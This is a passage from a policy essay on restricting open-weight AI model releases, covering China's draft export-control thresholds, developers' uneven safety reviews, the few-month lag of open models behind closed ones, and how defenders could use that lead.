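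China supports open models but has begun to prepare limits. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source as well as security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. A draft of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban exports of some cyberattack tools and require a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests: 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion weights, or a world-leading position. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* explains the last test as a place in the world's top ten. A ranking is an odd measure of danger, because ten models will always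 be in the top ten, however safe they are.

The draft is less strict on open releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that it excludes technology that is already public. The government also plans automatic licences for open-source exports, though even these could notify officials of a release and let them add conditions later. These concessions are not law yet. A temporary rule in force since October requires registration of certain technology exports, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. It may well cover open licences, since they give that permission to everyone in the world.

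Developers' own practice still varies widely. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had a framework for filtering inputs but no further tests of dangerous abilities. Both companies may have improved since then. A regulator comparing their releases with Z.AI's would need a common test, because "security review" can mean many different things.

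### How much time a national restriction buys

A country can stop its own companies from publishing a model, but a foreign developer may publish one just as capable a few months later. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In 2024 it had found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for cyberattacks at four to seven months.

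Stopping an American company from publishing the best model in the world would gain the United States roughly four months, but stopping a model no better than one Chinese developers have already released would gain it nothing. Most of the capable open models Hedlin lists are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, so a general American ban would mostly block models that are no better than those already available. The four-month gap could widen if the leading companies made it harder to train on their models' answers, or disappear if a foreign company took the lead.

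A general ban would still lead many users to turn to Chinese models, because American developers would stop publishing theirs. An article in Just Security argues that most universities, start-ups and governments can't build a leading model themselves and will adapt whatever open model they can get. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the congressional report that Uren summarises. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare models and prices, so the share across the whole economy may be quite different.

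A narrow threshold avoids most of this loss. If the rule covers only models that would add a serious new danger to what is already public, American developers can keep publishing everything else. The few models it holds back are also the ones for which it is most likely to achieve a delay of several months.

An agreement between the main AI powers could make the delay longer. China's draft and Alibaba's decision suggest that Beijing also sees reasons to keep some weights at home, though it may care more about keeping an advantage than about preventing misuse. The governments would need to share a list of abilities and accept each other's tests, but their laws could differ. An open violation would be easy to detect because anyone can download a published model and test it. But detection would come after the release, so the penalties would need to be large enough to discourage the first violation.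 A developer could also leak a model anonymously.

Even four months can be useful if defenders know what to do with them. Suppose they get early access to a model that finds security holes, and repair a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After n months they have repaired

1 − 0.8ⁿ

of them, which is 59 per cent after four months and 79 per cent after seven. A government could spend part of the interval helping the slowest organisations install repairs. For biological weapons, four months is enough for DNA suppliers to tighten their checks on orders, but far too short for a new vaccine.
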